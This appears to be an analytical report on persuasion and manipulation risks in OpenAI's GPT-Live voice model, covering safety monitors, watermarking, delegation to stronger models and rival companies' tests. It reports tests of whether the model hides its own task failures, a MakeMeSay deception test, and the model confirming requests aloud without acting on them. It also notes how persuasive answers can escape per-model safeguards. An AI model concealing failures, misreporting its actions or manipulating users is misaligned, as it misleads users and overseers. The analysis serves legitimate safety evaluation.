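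In ChatGPT, separate systems check the conversation as it happens. If they detect something potentially unsafe, they can steer GPT-Live towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken warning or end the call. These checks are useful against a scam script, which contains recognisable warning signs such as a request for a password. They are much less likely to catch a one-sided but lawful argument about immigration.

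Since 31 July, OpenAI has also put a watermark in supported audio from GPT-Live, and anyone can check a recording for it with a public tool. The watermark could help an investigator or journalist trace a fake call afterwards. During the call, though, the person who answered would have to record the caller, upload the file and wait for a result before deciding what to do.

According to kv.by, OpenAI also tested whether GPT-Live-1.1 hides its own failures, which is a different kind of deception. The main version disclosed problems in programming tasks more often than its predecessor, while Quip did so slightly less often. When OpenAI cut off internet access, the smaller model did better than before and the larger one did worse. An assistant that reports it could not finish a task is more trustworthy in general, but it might still exaggerate the evidence for a policy.

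### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, GPT-Live would have needed a persuasion rating before release. The revised framework of April 2025 has no persuasion category. OpenAI said at the time that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

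The revised framework also limits the risks OpenAI tracks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Persuasion doesn't fit these criteria well. OpenAI showed with GPT-4o that it can be measured, but its harm would usually come from many small changes of opinion, most of which fade, and it is hard to identify a moment when thousands of people are injured. There is a reasonable case for handling persuasion through usage rules and enforcement, because an honest user and a covert propaganda campaign can make the same argument for a higher minimum wage, and a capability test can't distinguish the two.

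Critics objected immediately. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change looked like a mistake as language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, argued that it ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* expressed more concern about a model that could persuade at the old Critical level.

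Addressing the critics' concerns requires different kinds of evidence. A small average effect on adults would be reassuring about elections, but it would not show that a child is safe with a voice assistant that tells bedtime stories, one of the uses OpenAI mentions for ChatGPT Voice. To detect a persuader powerful enough to threaten a society, OpenAI would have to keep testing new models, even if every model so far scored far below that level.

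OpenAI's replacement measures also deal mainly with people who misuse its models on purpose. A ban on political campaigning doesn't stop a model from favoring one side when an ordinary user raises a political question, as GPT-4o did in the feminism experiment. The Model Spec can require a model to be even-handed, but checking whether it is requires testing how it affects users' views. The usage rules and the old persuasion tests therefore don't replace each other, and OpenAI could have kept the tests without making model releases depend on the results.

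The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on 17 November, covers the three tracked categories on the new list: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### A stronger model's safeguards and its arguments

GPT-Live can delegate, which means passing questions to a stronger model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews launches, concluded that GPT-Live without delegation could not plausibly be rated High in any tracked category. When GPT-Live does delegate, OpenAI relies on the stronger model's safeguards. Unlike that assessment, the two sets of spoken safety tests ran with delegation on, as in the real product.

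This reasoning works well for biology and chemistry. If someone asks GPT-Live how to make a dangerous pathogen, the danger comes from the information, and speaking it aloud does not add to that danger. If GPT-5.5, the background model at launch, refuses to answer, GPT-Live does not get the stronger model's answer. OpenAI also limits what GPT-Live can do by itself in cybersecurity. It cannot run code and has little access to tools except through the models it delegates to.

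Persuasive answers often contain nothing for a model to refuse. Suppose a user asks whether their city should charge people for driving in its centre. GPT-5.5 can search for results from other cities and return the strongest ones, and no safeguard will block them. GPT-Live then presents them in a friendly voice, pauses when the user hesitates and answers objections immediately. Testing each model separately would not measure how persuasive they are together.

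A voice product can answer hard questions much more accurately when it delegates them to another model. GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, when it used GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode (*One model talks another one thinks*). If AI persuades people mainly through facts, better access to facts could make GPT-Live more persuasive than earlier voice models even if it sounded the same. But Chen and colleagues found that citing evidence made little difference, so the gain could be small.

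The spoken format limits how much of that knowledge the user hears. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live to its programming assistant, Codex, includes the instruction "Reply in two short spoken sentences." A written answer from the stronger model about driving charges might contain six statistics and a warning that most of the studies lasted only a year. A two-sentence reply has room for perhaps two of the statistics, so it could easily keep the most striking evidence and lose the warning.

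GPT-Live also has to recognise when to delegate. According to Diario TI, some developers found that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without passing it on. If it likewise answers a political question without passing it to GPT-5.5, the user doesn't get GPT-5.5's knowledge or safeguards.

OpenAI used a related shortcut for AI self-improvement, running no tests in that category because GPT-Live was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. That is sensible, since a model that is worse at reasoning is unlikely to be better at AI research. The same shortcut would be unsafe for persuasion, because a less intelligent model might still have more influence if people like its voice or feel that it is paying attention to them.

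The version for outside developers, released on 10 September, makes it harder to rely on inherited safeguards. Developers can connect GPT-Live-1 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship text model at the time, or to another company's model, whose safeguards may be weaker. They can also have the agent take phone calls and set its tone, pace and conversational style with written instructions. Choosing a tone is now an advertised feature, although red teamers worried in 2024 about what would happen if someone told GPT-4o to speak emphatically.

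GPT-Live's voice costs $0.05 a minute, so 100,000 five-minute calls would cost $25,000, plus charges for the background model and the phone calls. OpenAI's usage policies apply to these calls, so the main protection against a covert political campaign is OpenAI's ability to detect it. OpenAI published results for turn-taking and customer-service tasks with this release, but none from safety tests.

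### Manipulation tests at other companies

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to OpenAI, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks, in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

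This threshold fits the concern about voice better than OpenAI's old threshold did, because it includes behaviour and allows for influence that builds up over several interactions. But Google also sells live conversation through Gemini Live, and Akbulut and colleagues' typed experiments can't show whether users are easier to manipulate when they hear Gemini than when they read it.

In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), participants rated their agreement with a claim, read a written argument by either a person or a version of Claude, and then rated the claim again. Arguments from Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, were about as persuasive as the human ones. Participants could not reply, so the experiment is less like a voice product than a typed conversation would be.

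xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 included a manipulation test without human participants. In the test, called MakeMeSay, one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. The test is cheap to repeat, and it shows whether a model can plan a deception over several turns. But a language model that receives text doesn't feel rushed by a fast talker or warm to a pleasant voice, so a good or bad score reveals little about people who use Grok's voice. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 dealt with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons, which left manipulation outside its main decisions about release.

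Developers compete on voice quality. Diario TI reports that Phonic 1 scored 87.1 points on a voice system index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, ahead of xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9 and GPT-Live-1 combined with GPT-6 Astra at 83.2. Customers can use results like these to choose a system. A higher-scoring system might also be more persuasive, for instance because it interrupts at better moments, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

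### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. The other three are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

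The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It pays particular attention to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect, which could include a pressing or pleading tone.

By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier. Signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed. OpenAI may therefore have studied manipulation without publishing the results, and the lack of a persuasion study in a system card doesn't prove that it did none. But outside researchers can't check an unpublished study or tell whether it used speech.

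The code also asks signatories to evaluate their models in the modalities, such as text or audio, that are relevant to each risk. This is a strong argument for testing manipulation in speech when a model talks to millions of people. But the code does not explicitly require such tests or prescribe experiments with listeners, and a developer could argue that typed conversations cover the risk well enough. To judge that argument, the AI Office would need a comparison between speech and text, which developers have not published.

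The code may not cover GPT-Live. Its strictest rules apply to models above a capability threshold, which the EU judges mainly by the amount of computing used in training, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-Live's size. GPT-5.5, the background model, is much more likely to qualify. If the rules covered only GPT-5.5, OpenAI could meet them with a text assessment of that model, even though users hear its answers from GPT-Live.
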